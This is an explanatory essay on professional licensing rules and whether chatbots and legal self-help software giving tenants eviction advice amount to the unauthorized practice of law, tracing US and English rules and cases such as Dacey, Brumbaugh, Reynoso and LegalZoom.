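# Professional licensing and AI advice: when automated help becomes regulated practice

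## Why do some kinds of advice need a licence?

Professional licensing laws reserve certain work for people who have met a profession's entry requirements. In most of the United States, that work includes giving legal advice. Someone without a law licence who does work that a jurisdiction reserves for lawyers commits the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Medicine and therapy have comparable rules, and all of these rules predate the chatbots that people now ask for these kinds of advice.

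Some tenants upload a photograph of an eviction notice to a chatbot and ask what to do. Lynn White, a Californian who was behind on rent and had lost a jury trial, represented herself using ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity. According to Tangermann, in *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer*, White overturned the eviction notice and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties.

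Useful help for a tenant facing eviction starts with the eviction notice. The Stanford Legal Design Lab points out that the tenant may have a defence if certain fields are wrong or missing. Some of the help a tenant needs is legal information, which means general statements about what the law is or how a procedure works. For example, California Courts' *Defenses you can use in an eviction court case* matches each defence to the boxes on the tenant's answer form, so a tenant whose landlord raised the rent above the legal limit can look up which two boxes to tick. Giving legal advice means applying the law to a particular person's facts and telling that person what to do. An adviser might tell a tenant that the notice gives too few days, so the tenant should file an answer by Friday and tick box 3i.

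A lawyer may give a tenant legal advice. In Delaware, so may a "qualified tenant advocate", a trained nonlawyer working within a legal aid organisation. Tenants may also work out the answer themselves, because rules against the unauthorised practice of law exempt people who represent themselves in court ("pro se" litigants). A friend generally may not give the advice, even if it is correct. Engstrom and Knowlton (2026), in *Unauthorized Practice*, count neighbours, social workers and courthouse clerks among the people whose help the rules restrict. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, discusses a litigant who took legal advice from ChatGPT, and argues that there would be a clear case against a friend who had given the same advice.

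### What stands behind a licensed answer

A licensed lawyer's advice comes with protections for the client. The lawyer has shown competence through study and examination before advising anyone. A lawyer acting for a tenant owes her loyalty, so cannot secretly work for the landlord too, and must keep her confidences. If the lawyer misses the filing deadline and the court orders the tenant out, she can complain to a regulator, which can suspend the lawyer or revoke the licence. She can also sue the lawyer for malpractice. Insurance, which some jurisdictions require and others leave optional, makes it more likely that she will be paid if she wins.

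A licence therefore provides some of its protection before the client gets advice and much of it after something has gone wrong. A chatbot can match a lawyer's answer without taking on any of these duties. The Tenants' Union of NSW, an Australian renters' group, warns its readers that AI "has no obligation to be correct, fair or confidential".

Rules against the unauthorised practice of law (UPL) protect this bundle of duties by barring unlicensed people from practising. A professional regulator can discipline only its own licensees. If outsiders could sell the same advice without the duties, they could undercut licensees, and clients would have to work out which duties bound each adviser. A ban prevents both problems, but it excludes competent outsiders as well as frauds because it tests whether the adviser holds a licence, not whether the advice is good.

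### Who makes the rules, and who enforces them

Each state has its own rules, and in most states the supreme court claims the power to define the practice of law. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' body whose model rules many states adapt, leaves the definition to each jurisdiction. Many of these definitions are very broad. Mississippi's highest court held in 1966 that "any exercise of intelligent choice" in advising others of their legal rights counted as practising law.

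Several bodies enforce the rules against unauthorized practice of law. *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (Rhode and Ricca, 2014) describes courts that punish offenders for contempt, and committees of the state bar or the supreme court that investigate complaints. Attorneys general and local prosecutors also bring cases. Most states treat unauthorized practice as a misdemeanour, and New York makes some forms of it a felony.

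Prosecution is still rare. Rhode and Ricca surveyed enforcement officials in 42 states and the District of Columbia in 2013, and 88% of those who answered the question reported ten or fewer court proceedings a year. Many matters ended with a warning or a cease-and-desist letter, and nine jurisdictions had told the American Bar Association that their enforcement was inactive or nonexistent. But a threat can be enough to stop people from offering help. In the 1970s Rhode was an intern at a legal aid office in New Haven that took new divorce cases only one day a month. The office wrote a do-it-yourself kit for everyone else, but dropped it after local bar officials threatened to file charges for unauthorised practice of law. An organisation has more to fear from such a threat than a helpful neighbour does, because it has a reputation and a budget to protect.

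### From the courtroom to the corporation

Early American rules were much narrower. They dealt mainly with who could appear in court, according to *How Lawyers Gained a Monopoly on the Practice of Law*, a timeline from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against such restrictions. Some states hardly limited even that. Kalish cites an 1842 New Hampshire law that let every citizen over 21 practise, and Indiana's 1851 constitution, which let every voter do so. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its supreme court rejected a brief that a litigant's unlicensed agent had signed, reasoning that the licensing statute protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

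By the early twentieth century banks were writing wills, title companies were drafting deeds, and automobile clubs were running legal departments for their members, so restrictions on legal practice began to target companies. New York banned corporations from practising law in 1909, and Illinois followed in 1917. In 1928 the ABA adopted Canon 35, an ethics rule against letting any "lay agency" come between lawyer and client. Engstrom and Stone's *Auto Clubs and the Lost Origins of the Access-to-Justice Crisis* traces what happened to the clubs. In 1929 the 1,100 or so clubs affiliated with the American Automobile Association handled 30,069 civil claims. Bar associations began suing the clubs during the Depression, and by about 1940 their legal departments had all but disappeared.

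The same campaign settled who would control the rules. During the 1920s the organised bar asked state legislatures to define the practice of law, but few did. Rigertas (2009), in *Lobbying and Litigating Against "Legal Bootleggers"*, finds signs that the bar feared being outlobbied by title companies and estate agents. In the 1930s it turned to the courts, filing hundreds of lawsuits and arguing that the constitution gave only judges the power to define legal practice. Most courts agreed. Rigertas connects that outcome to a lasting difference between law and medicine. Legislatures regulate medicine and have created several levels of licence, so that in most states a nurse practitioner can diagnose and treat patients without a physician's supervision. The nearest equivalent in law is the paralegal, who must work under a lawyer. Roughly a dozen states have begun letting trained nonlawyers do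 limited legal work, but only in recent years.

### England and Wales: a short list

England and Wales start from the opposite end. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities and leaves the rest open. The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities*, published by the body that oversees the profession's regulators, lists them:

- appearing before a court
- conducting litigation
- preparing certain property and court documents
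- preparing probate papers
- notarial work
- administering oaths

Legal advice is not on the list of activities that require a licence in England. A friend, a charity or a software company may tell a tenant that her notice is invalid and what she should do about it. But they commit a crime if they conduct her court case for her, unless an exemption applies or the court gives permission. It is also an offence to pretend to be a barrister, which is a form of "holding out", or presenting oneself or a product as a licensed professional or an equivalent.

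Clients of unregulated advisers lose some of the protections that come with licensing. In 2013 the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, asked whether it should also cover unregulated providers, which the trade news site Legal Futures numbered at 130,000. That year the Legal Services Board dropped an inquiry into whether general legal advice should be reserved for licensed providers. Legal Futures' *Reserved activities set to stay as they are for now* reports that the Board has since decided a full review of the list of reserved activities is not justified for now. Unlike general legal advice, immigration advice has its own statutory regime.

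One small test suggests that restricting work to licensed professionals matters less to quality than American regulators assume. In England and Wales, people don't need a licence to write wills for others. When experts assessed 101 wills there in 2011, a quarter fell below basic standards, and Engstrom and Knowlton report that wills written by solicitors failed as often as those written by other providers.

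### Whom the rules protect

Bar associations defend rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) as protection for the public. A tenant usually discovers that legal advice was bad when she loses her case, and a refund is not much use by then, so there is value in screening advisers beforehand.

Engstrom and Knowlton, who support reform, include some evidence that favours lawyers in their review of nearly a century of studies. In appeals over American veterans' benefits in the 2024 fiscal year, claimants won 42.7% of the time with a lawyer, 37.5% with an accredited nonlawyer agent and 29.7% with no representative. A 2017 study of unemployment hearings in Washington, D.C., found a wider gap between lawyers and nonlawyers. Unrepresented workers won 47.6% of cases against employers who had lawyers and 67.5% against employers who had nonlawyers. Much of that gap arose because the nonlawyers'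 firms often skipped hearings to save money. When their representatives attended, they won about as often as lawyers.

Other comparisons found that nonlawyers did as well as lawyers or better. Richard Moorhead, Alan Paterson and Avrom Sherr studied a pilot in England and Wales in which solicitors and nonlawyer agencies did the same publicly contracted work. They drew on data from 82,705 closed cases, had solicitors grade a set of files, and sent in researchers posing as clients. The nonlawyers got significantly better results. In Michigan child-protection cases, trained nonlawyers did as well as trained lawyers and better than lawyers without the special training. Across these studies, specialisation seems to predict good work better than a law degree does. None of the studies assigned clients at random, so the nonlawyers may have had easier cases. They also tested trained people, some of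 whom worked under supervision, so the results do not necessarily apply to software.

In Rhode and Ricca's survey of enforcers, 84% saw unauthorized practice as a threat to the public, but 69% could not recall a serious injury in the past year. Almost all who could recall one named immigration fraud, in which clients typically paid large sums and got nothing. These answers do not show that harm is rare, because victims may well stay silent, especially undocumented immigrants. But the answers suggest that the known harm is concentrated in immigration advice, which England regulates separately while leaving most other advice open to anyone.

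The rival account holds that the rules protect lawyers' incomes. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the lawyers who led the campaign. Engstrom and Stone quote Jack Dworken, who brought several suits against auto clubs and similar companies, explaining in 1931 that the fight was for the "benefit" of new lawyers who needed work. Richard Merrick, who litigated against clubs in Washington, asked what chance a young lawyer had against banks, accountants and estate agents. The bar's choice of targets is even stronger evidence. Many of the clubs' legal staff were licensed lawyers who had passed the exams and were subject to discipline, so neither incompetence nor lack of oversight could explain the suits. The bar's remaining argument was that a lawyer on a club's payroll might put the club before the member. Courts still take that concern seriously, and a federal appeals court accepted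 it in 2019 when it upheld North Carolina's ban on corporate practice. Protectionism was plainly a large part of the motive in the 1930s. That is a reason to ask for evidence that the rules are beneficial today, but it doesn't prove that they aren't. More recently, enforcers in 42% of the jurisdictions that answered told Rhode and Ricca that at least half of the complaints they received came from lawyers.

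Congress funds civil legal aid through the Legal Services Corporation, whose *LSC Budget Request FY 2027* states that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. The corporation's grantees turn away 49% of the eligible people who apply. The 92% comes from a survey of about 5,000 adults for the corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), in which 46% of those who had not sought legal help for a problem gave cost as a reason. Engstrom and Knowlton estimate that even fairly inexperienced lawyers charge around $300 an hour. UPL rules are only one cause of the shortage, and the corporation's own remedy is funding, for which it asked Congress for $2.1 billion. Still, the figures matter when comparing chatbots with lawyers, because many tenants would realistically get no answer without a chatbot.

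Regulators who want better evidence can run a sandbox, a programme that temporarily waives some rules for approved providers while supervising them and requiring them to report data. Utah opened the first American sandbox for legal services in 2020, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads*.

Outside such programmes, a developer still has to decide what an assistant does with the eviction notice. The assistant can refuse to help. It can defer, which means helping with the groundwork, such as listing the dates on the notice and the defences that might apply, but leaving a specific judgment to a licensed professional. For example, it could tell the tenant that a lawyer should decide with her whether to contest the eviction or settle. Or it can escalate the matter to a human who can act on it, such as a reviewing lawyer, or an emergency service if the landlord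 is forcing the door. Refusing avoids giving the tenant a wrong answer, but she still faces the same deadline. Deferring works only if she can reach a lawyer, and legal aid offices turn away about half of the eligible people who ask.

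## What separates legal information from legal advice?

American courts have no single test for telling legal information from legal advice. John Greacen, who trains court staff, searched the appellate cases in the 1990s and found that judges had universally declined to define unauthorized practice, deciding case by case instead. In *No Legal Advice* (1995), he wrote that a clerk asked to define legal advice would give no answer or a circular one, such as "giving advice about the law".

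When courts do define the practice of law, the definition can be as broad as Mississippi's. In 1933 the Illinois Supreme Court fined an association of Cook County property owners $2,500 for practising law. The association had collected money from taxpayers and hired licensed lawyers to challenge property taxes in court. *People ex rel. Courtney v. Association of Real Estate Tax-Payers* (1933) took its definition from an earlier case against a bank. The definition covered preparing "legal instruments of all kinds", "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law, and any service that needs "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". Taken literally, the last part includes an estate agent explaining what a deposit is for. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) quoted the same definition in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of practising law through ChatGPT.

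Courts usually decide disputes on narrower grounds, looking at whether the adviser applied the law to one person's facts, prepared a legal document, invited reliance, posed as a lawyer or used professional judgment.

### Applying the law to one person's facts

New York's highest court applied this test, the usual one, in a case about *How to Avoid Probate!*, estate planner Norman Dacey's guide to passing on property without the court process that normally follows a death. The book had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of forms, and sold some 600,000 copies. The New York County Lawyers' Association took Dacey to court, where a judge fined him $250 and banned the book's sale in the state.

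An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1967, with only Justice Stevens dissenting. He wrote in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey* that legal practice means "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation". A book gives every buyer the same text, and its author does not become a reader's lawyer just because the reader finds the solution to his own problem in it. New York's highest court sided with Stevens by six votes to one, according to Time's *Probate*. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the publication exception, anyone may publish legal forms and instructions addressed to the general public.

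Connecticut's courts had already ruled against Dacey, who met customers there, supervised them as they filled in his forms, and prepared wills and trusts to suit their circumstances. He also earned a 6% commission on the fund shares he sold them. Stevens accepted that this case was different. Dacey could sell his forms to anyone but not choose among them for a customer.

Courts apply a similar rule to their own staff. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Safe Harbor Policy* (2015), last amended in September 2025, defines legal advice as guidance on an individual's rights and obligations "in light of the particular facts and circumstances". A desk card for clerks, Illinois Courts' *What information Can I Provide to Court Users?* (2025), summarizes this as "should versus could". Clerks can tell someone who asks how to serve papers on an opponent that there are three approved methods, but not which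 one to use. Greacen (2022), in *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, suggests that staff answer questions beginning with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", and decline those that ask "should" or "whether". He counts 38 states that have adopted guidance or training based on the distinction.

Greacen designed that rule to keep courts impartial. He worried that a clerk who recommended a course of action would be taking one party's side. He did not see wrong information as the main danger, because lawyers themselves ask clerks about procedure. A private adviser has no duty to be neutral between the parties, so a developer who copies the clerks' rule into a chatbot is adopting a limit meant for a different problem.

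The test is also hard to apply because fitting law to facts is a matter of degree. Minnesota lets court staff run a parent's figures through a child support calculator, which applies a legal formula to one family's assumed circumstances. A 2015 plan for an online court portal proposed showing litigants how often each route through a case succeeds. The plan argued that this would not be legal advice because the portal would not recommend anything. But a tenant who learns that one defence usually wins and another usually loses hardly needs a recommendation to choose between them.

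### Preparing legal documents

Document preparation seems to offer a clearer test, since a court can see whether someone prepared a document. Illinois applied this approach to a real estate broker who filed property-tax complaints for owners. Each complaint needed the signature of the owner or a lawyer, and a lawyer named Jiro Yamaguchi signed many of them. In the disciplinary case that followed in 1987, Yamaguchi faced charges of helping the broker practise law (Munson, 2026, *Broker's Legal Analysis in Tax Appeals Deemed Unauthorized Practice*).

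People prepare documents with legal effects all the time, and few would say that filling in a standard form always takes a lawyer. Stevens made this point in *Dacey*, quoting an Oregon court. Courts have therefore had to distinguish drafting a document from recording what someone else has decided. The scrivener rule, named after the old word for a copyist, allows the latter.

The leading example is *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh*, decided by the Florida Supreme Court in 1978. Marilyn Brumbaugh ran "Marilyn's Secretarial Service", which charged $50 to type the papers for an uncontested divorce. She had helped several hundred customers in two years. She kept four sets of divorce papers, asked customers about custody and support, picked the set that fitted, and told them where to file. The court held that this was practicing law without a license. Brumbaugh could sell forms and printed explanations,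 and could type up a form if she copied only what the customer had given her in writing. She could not correct errors or omissions, or ask or answer questions about which form to use, how to fill it in or where to file it.

Under the ruling, a typist who noticed a mistake would have to type it and hand it back without comment. Critics objected, and in 1987 the Florida Supreme Court allowed limited conversation about forms it had approved. Sellers of those forms can now point out errors in what customers have written, according to The Florida Bar. For other forms, the rulebook that The Florida Bar (2026) publishes still describes a service that types what customers supply in writing. In Illinois, by contrast, court staff may check whether a form is complete but not whether it is accurate. They may write down a person's answers word for word if a disability, poor literacy or limited English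 prevents the person from doing so.

### Reliance and the client relationship

The Florida court justified stopping Brumbaugh on the ground that her customers "placed some reliance upon her" to prepare the papers properly. Stevens had used similar reasoning to protect Dacey. He wrote that a book's buyer has no relationship of confidence and trust with its author, and that every case of unlawful practice had involved some kind of employment, express or implied.

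In *Brumbaugh*, though, the court required very little to establish reliance. No customer thought Brumbaugh was a lawyer, and none had complained. Members of the Florida Bar started the case. If trusting a typist to get the papers right is enough, almost any useful help creates reliance.

Judges have also guessed at how much people rely on different sources. The Florida court assumed that readers would take legal publications "for what they are worth", and Stevens doubted that people with enough property to need a trust would rely completely on a printed form. Neither opinion cited evidence of how readers behave. Chatbot users may well be more trusting. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which lay people often did not check a chatbot's legal answers, or checked them by asking another chatbot. That makes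 chatbots look more like Brumbaugh than like Dacey's book. But reliance is a poor guide to harm, because a tenant will rely just as heavily on a correct deadline as on a wrong one.

### Holding out

Alaska's rule avoids most of these difficulties. According to *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a policy paper from the National Center for State Courts, a person breaks the rule only by claiming to be a lawyer and also either representing someone before a court or tribunal, or being paid to give legal advice or prepare legal documents. A paid adviser who is honest about having no licence can therefore, at least in theory, tell a tenant exactly what to do. Georgia bars anyone but a licensed lawyer from "rendering or furnishing legal services or advice", whatever the person claims to be. The paper offers a rule like Alaska's as one of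 three ways for states to make room for AI tools.

A holding-out rule is easy to follow and stops impostors, but it does nothing about honest incompetence. Someone who admits to having no licence can still give a tenant the wrong deadline. That may be why many states go further. Soon after *Brumbaugh*, the Florida Bar pursued another seller of divorce kits in *The Florida Bar v. Furman* (1979), a Florida Supreme Court case. The Bar did not contend that Furman had posed as a lawyer or that any customer had suffered harm.

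### Professional judgment, and work a machine could do

Many states ask whether the adviser used legal judgment. In 1997, an Oregon appeals court defined the practice of law as using professional judgment to apply legal principles to another person's "individualized needs". The best-known case about work that involves no such judgment involved a lawyer seeking overtime pay.

David Lola held a California law licence but lived in North Carolina, where he reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden for fifteen months. He earned $25 an hour and worked 45 to 55 hours a week. By his account, he looked for search terms and sorted documents into categories, all chosen by others, and sometimes blacked out passages according to a protocol. American employers must generally pay extra for hours above forty a week, but not to licensed lawyers who are practising law. To claim overtime pay, Lola had to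 argue that his work was not legal practice, and a trial judge dismissed his claim.

The federal appeals court in New York revived Lola's lawsuit in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom* (2015). Judge Pooler's opinion concluded that practising law in North Carolina requires "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment". By Lola's account, he had used none and had "provided services that a machine could have provided". Pooler noted that both sides had agreed at the hearing that a person reviewing documents does not practise law by doing tasks that a machine could do entirely.

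If that point were taken literally and applied beyond document review, everything a machine can do would fall outside legal practice. In 2015 a machine could sort documents by search term, but a chatbot today can choose a tenant's defence and write her answer to the court. Drafting an eviction answer would therefore not be legal practice, whoever did it. A neighbour could do it for a fee, and a law firm whose junior lawyers spent their days drafting such answers might owe those lawyers overtime. The work reserved for lawyers would shrink with each new model, without any court or legislature having decided that it should.

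*Lola* gives little support for going that far. Both sides had conceded the point about machines, so the court did not have to decide it. The case was at an early stage, when judges must accept the plaintiff's version of events, and it concerned a worker's pay rather than a client's protection. The court based its decision on the lack of judgment in Lola's work and used the comparison with a machine to describe mindless sorting. A later ruling against another contract lawyer fits this narrower reading. Law and the Workplace's *Federal Court Says Document Review by Contract Attorney Is Exempt Work* (2016) reports that the lawyer, Henig, had marked some documents as "key" and commented on whether others might be privileged (protected from disclosure). The court held that this took professional judgment, so he was practising law.

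On the narrower reading, choosing a defence still calls for legal judgment even when software can do it well. Treating judgment as something only people exercise would mean that software never practises law. The same sentence would then be lawful from a chatbot and unlawful from a neighbour, although the tenant would face the same risk if it were wrong. Judgment is also hard to use as a test in practice, because readers cannot tell from a reply how it was produced. A simple program with fixed rules can produce the same sentence as a lawyer who has thought hard about the case.

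### One eviction, five replies

Suppose a tenant receives court papers in an eviction case on 2 March and has ten days from then to answer. She asks an assistant that never claims to be a lawyer. The table shows five replies it might give and how each would probably fare under each test.

| Reply | Applies law to her facts? | Uses legal judgment? | Prepares a legal document? | Creates reliance? | Holds out as a lawyer? |
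|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General rule:** "Tenants have a limited time to file an answer." | No | No | No | Little | No |
| **Local deadline:** "In your county, tenants have ten days." | Barely | No | No | Some | No |
| **Her own deadline:** "Your answer is due on 12 March." | Yes | Little | No | Yes | No |
| **Which defence:** "Your notice was too short, so raise that." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
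| **Finished answer:** a completed form, ready to sign and file | Yes, unless she supplied every word | Yes, unless she supplied every word | Yes | Yes | No |

The tests disagree most about the tenant's own deadline. Telling her that her answer is due on 12 March looks like advice under the Illinois policy's definition, because it states her obligation in light of her circumstances, but like information under Greacen's rule of thumb, because she asked a "when" question. Counting ten days takes no legal judgment, though it might take some to decide whether a holiday or the way the papers arrived changes the count. Yet she will rely on this reply more than on most, because a tenant who misses the deadline can lose without a hearing.

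Whether the assistant practised law in preparing the finished answer depends on how the form was filled in. If the tenant wrote every entry and the assistant only copied them, *Brumbaugh* allows it. But if the assistant chose the defence and worded it, every test except holding out points to legal practice. The two forms could be identical, so a judge could not tell from the form alone who had written the entries.

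The choice of state matters even more. All five replies, including the finished answer, are lawful under Alaska's rule because the assistant does not pose as a lawyer. Under a literal reading of the 1933 Illinois definition, even stating the general rule might count as practice, because it takes some degree of legal knowledge.

None of the tests tracks the risk of harm very closely. A tenant who is told that the local deadline is twenty days when it is ten may lose her home, yet that statement counts as information under almost every test. Advising her to raise a defence that plainly applies is much less dangerous, but under most tests only a lawyer may do it.

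### Why the line fits chatbots badly

The publication exception and the scrivener rule both work by separating legal knowledge from the customer's facts, which a lawyer combines. Dacey's book contained legal knowledge but nothing about the individual reader, and a typist who obeys *Brumbaugh* has the customer's facts but may not add legal knowledge. A chatbot routinely combines them. It has the reach of Dacey's book, and it fits the forms to the customer as Dacey did at his meetings in Connecticut. A conversation can also move from the general rule to a finished answer in a few minutes, as the tenant adds facts one at a time.

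To show how language models' answers to legal questions have changed, Escher and colleagues compared three OpenAI models' replies to someone who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. GPT-2, from 2019, rambled about working for the company for ten years. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, said it was not a lawyer and offered general information. GPT-5.5 Pro, from 2026, assumed the user was in California and said the employer would very likely treat the outburst as an immediate resignation.

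They also turned 65 court rulings against unlicensed advisers into test conversations and ran them on 23 current and recent models. An automatic classifier judged that 58.4% of the replies amounted to unauthorized practice. The prompts were designed to draw out that kind of help, so the figure does not measure how often this happens in everyday use.

Escher and colleagues point out that courts generally look at what an adviser does rather than at the medium, so personal advice is still legal advice when a chatbot gives it. This makes many chatbot replies easy to classify, but it also discourages asking questions and correcting mistakes, which a good adviser does and which the court in *Brumbaugh* told a typist not to do. Four specialist lawyers who reviewed 40 of the test conversations complained that the chatbots had failed to ask for essential facts. In some immigration cases, the resulting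 advice could have made migrants more visible to the officials seeking to deport them.

Stating a rule differs from recommending a course of action, and a court clerk has good reason to do only the former, so NCSC's paper overstates the case when it concludes that the distinction between information and advice "simply no longer makes sense". But the distinction can do harm as a safety rule for chatbots. A chatbot that strictly followed *Brumbaugh* could give the tenant a blank answer form and a general explanation of eviction, but could not ask when she received the papers or tell her that she had ticked the wrong box.

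## How have courts and regulators treated legal self-help software?

Long before chatbots appeared, companies sold programs that asked users questions and filled in legal forms. These programs follow fixed rules, so the same answers always produce the same document. Regulators and customers still went to court over whether selling them amounts to practising law.

### Quicken Family Lawyer

In the 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 legal forms, including leases, premarital agreements and seven kinds of will. The packaging said the program would "interview you in a logical order, tailoring documents to your situation", according to CaseBriefsCo's *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. When a user first opened it, a notice warned that the program could not provide specific information for the user's exact situation.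 The notice was not on the box, and after the first use the user had to look for it in the help menu.

The Texas committee that enforces the state's unauthorized practice rules sued to stop sales of Parsons Technology's program. Parsons replied that practising law requires personal contact between adviser and client. In January 1999 Barefoot Sanders, a federal trial judge in Dallas, ruled for the committee and banned the program from sale in Texas. According to PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, he reasoned that Texas defined legal practice by the skill a service required, and that the statute did not mention personal contact. He concluded that selling the program was practising law because it helped users pick a form and then tailored it to them.

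The ban ended that same year. A bill to exempt self-help materials was already before the state legislature, and House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) summarizes the debate. Supporters said there were no documented consumer complaints about such materials, while complaints against lawyers were common. Opponents answered that a client with an incompetent lawyer can turn to the courts or the State Bar, but someone misled by a program has no such remedy. They also worried about "cyber lawyers", videos of lawyers or actors who would question the user and give an opinion on the user's own problem.

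The bill first required products to carry a notice that no Texas lawyer had prepared them. Critics asked what a publisher should print if a Texas lawyer had helped. Under the version that passed, selling software is not practising law if the product states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit ruled on Parsons's appeal in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* (1999). It quoted the new law and cancelled the ban in two paragraphs, without saying whether Sanders had read the old law correctly.

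The Texas exemption depends entirely on whether a program includes the required notice, regardless of how good its advice is. A program that gives a tenant the wrong deadline still qualifies if it includes the notice.

### Bankruptcy software that chose for the user

In 2002, Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' access to the "Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine", a website run by Henry Ihejirika, who was not a lawyer. Reynoso typed in his debts, income and property, and the site produced a complete set of bankruptcy forms. It also chose his exemptions, the legal provisions that let a bankrupt person keep certain property. One form cited a section of California's civil procedure code that Reynoso testified he had never typed in.

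The site described itself as "an expert system" that "knows the law", offered service comparable to a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer", and sold access to a "vault" of supposed loopholes. Federal law requires non-lawyers who prepare bankruptcy papers for pay to sign them and disclose the fee, but the software entered "Not Applicable" in the space for the preparer's signature. It also added a statement, in Reynoso's name and under penalty of perjury, that he had prepared everything himself without legal advice.

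The official handling Reynoso's bankruptcy noticed errors in the papers and asked who had helped him. The case reached the federal appeals court for the western states, where Judge Betty Fletcher (2007) held in *In re Reynoso* that the company had prepared the documents, even though no employee had met Reynoso and he had printed them himself. The software had reworded his answers and determined where each one went.

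Fletcher based the unauthorized practice ruling on "several features" of the business "taken together". The company had held itself out as having legal expertise. Its software chose the schedule for each fact, selected the exemptions and supplied the legal citations, which amounted to personalised advice. The trial court had fined the company, barred it from preparing bankruptcy papers in northern California and, judging the service practically worthless, ordered it to return a year's fees to customers there. The appeals court left all of that in place.

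*Reynoso* is the clearest American judgment against a legal program, but Fletcher limited its scope, writing in a footnote that the court expressed "no view as to whether software alone" would be practising law. The company had also behaved unusually badly, making false statements to the court and advertising ways to hide a bankruptcy from credit bureaus. The case is therefore weak evidence of how judges would treat an honest company whose program chose the same exemptions.

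### LegalZoom in Missouri

LegalZoom was a more respectable defendant. Its customers answered an online questionnaire, and the company sent them a finished will, a set of company papers or another document. Parloff (2011), in *Can software practice law?*, compares such services to the tax program TurboTax and notes that one of LegalZoom's founders was Robert Shapiro, a lawyer for O.J. Simpson.

Todd Janson, who had paid $121.95 for a will, sued in Missouri in December 2009. Two men who had bought company papers joined the suit a month later. A federal judge let the three represent every Missouri customer since late 2004. They argued that Missouri forbids people without a law licence to charge for preparing legal documents. They did not argue that the documents were flawed, and none of the three had believed he was getting legal advice.

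In *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*, Judge Nanette Laughrey (2011) describes how the service worked, which was not in dispute. The questionnaire skipped questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant, so customers who said they had no children were not asked about children. An employee checked the answers for spelling, gaps and inconsistencies. Software then inserted the answers into a template written by lawyers from other states and deleted the parts that did not apply. An employee fixed the page breaks and mailed the document to the customer, who had not yet seen it. LegalZoom told its customer service staff that they would be fired if they gave legal advice.

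LegalZoom compared its website to the printed divorce kits that the Missouri Supreme Court had allowed in 1978. Judge Laughrey thought the website was nearly the opposite, because buyers of a kit chose the provisions themselves and knew they were responsible for getting them right, whereas LegalZoom's advertising told customers to answer a few simple questions, after which "LegalZoom takes over". The advertisements also said that LegalZoom was not a law firm, but this did not persuade her.

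Laughrey gave two more reasons, which have different implications for services without human reviewers. She wrote that the service went beyond self-help "because of the role played by its human employees", which implies that LegalZoom could have made it lawful by removing the proofreaders. But she also wrote that a person had programmed the questionnaire using Missouri law, and that there was "little or no difference" between this and a Missouri lawyer interviewing a client. By that reasoning, the service would still be unlawful without the proofreaders, because people write every program.

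In Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis*, the contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams attacked the first argument. The employees did clerical work that nobody would call legal practice, so it made little sense for the case to depend on them. The argument also puts a company at greater legal risk if it checks for a misspelt name than if it lets the mistake through. Florida's rule similarly required the typist to copy errors without comment. Adams suggested dropping the regulation of such products and letting customers sue if a faulty document cost them money.

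Balasubramani (2011), in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice*, attributed the ruling to LegalZoom's marketing. LegalZoom was essentially a document generator, but its advertisements did not present customers as self-reliant people using it to draft their own documents.

Laughrey's order let most of the case against LegalZoom go to trial, without finding the company liable. LegalZoom won only on patent and trademark applications, which federal law governs. The two sides settled eleven days before the trial was due to start. According to the customers' lawyers in *Plaintiffs' Suggestions in Support of Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement Agreement*, LegalZoom would make $6 million available, including up to $1.8 million in lawyers' fees. Missouri law allows triple damages for recent purchases, so customers who had bought since December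 2007 could claim about 163% of what they had paid, and earlier customers about 54%.

The company also agreed to drop the phrase "LegalZoom takes over", show customers a sample before they bought, have a Missouri lawyer review its templates, and offer each buyer a free consultation with a Missouri lawyer. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to *LegalZoom Settles with Missouri* (2011) on Josh Blackman's blog. Courts have continued to cite Laughrey's order as though it had decided the matter, and a Maryland bankruptcy court quoted its passages on LegalZoom's advertising in 2022.

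### The same company in the Carolinas

South Carolina reached the opposite conclusion about much the same product. In 2012, T. Travis Medlock, a former state attorney general, asked the state's supreme court to declare that LegalZoom was practising law. The court appointed Judge Clifton Newman to investigate. According to LawNext (2014), Newman found that the software recorded customers' answers "verbatim" and worked like "a 'mail merge' program", which inserts names and addresses into a standard letter. In effect, he treated LegalZoom as a scrivener. In March 2014 the court adopted his report and held that LegalZoom's practices were lawful.

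Newman's description is hard to reconcile with the Missouri record, which shows LegalZoom doing things a mail merge does not. Its software deleted clauses that did not apply, and the company decided which government form a new business needed and which of two methods to use to register a trademark. The difference may partly be because Medlock and LegalZoom had already settled and were jointly asking Newman to recommend approval, so neither side had a reason to dispute a favourable account.

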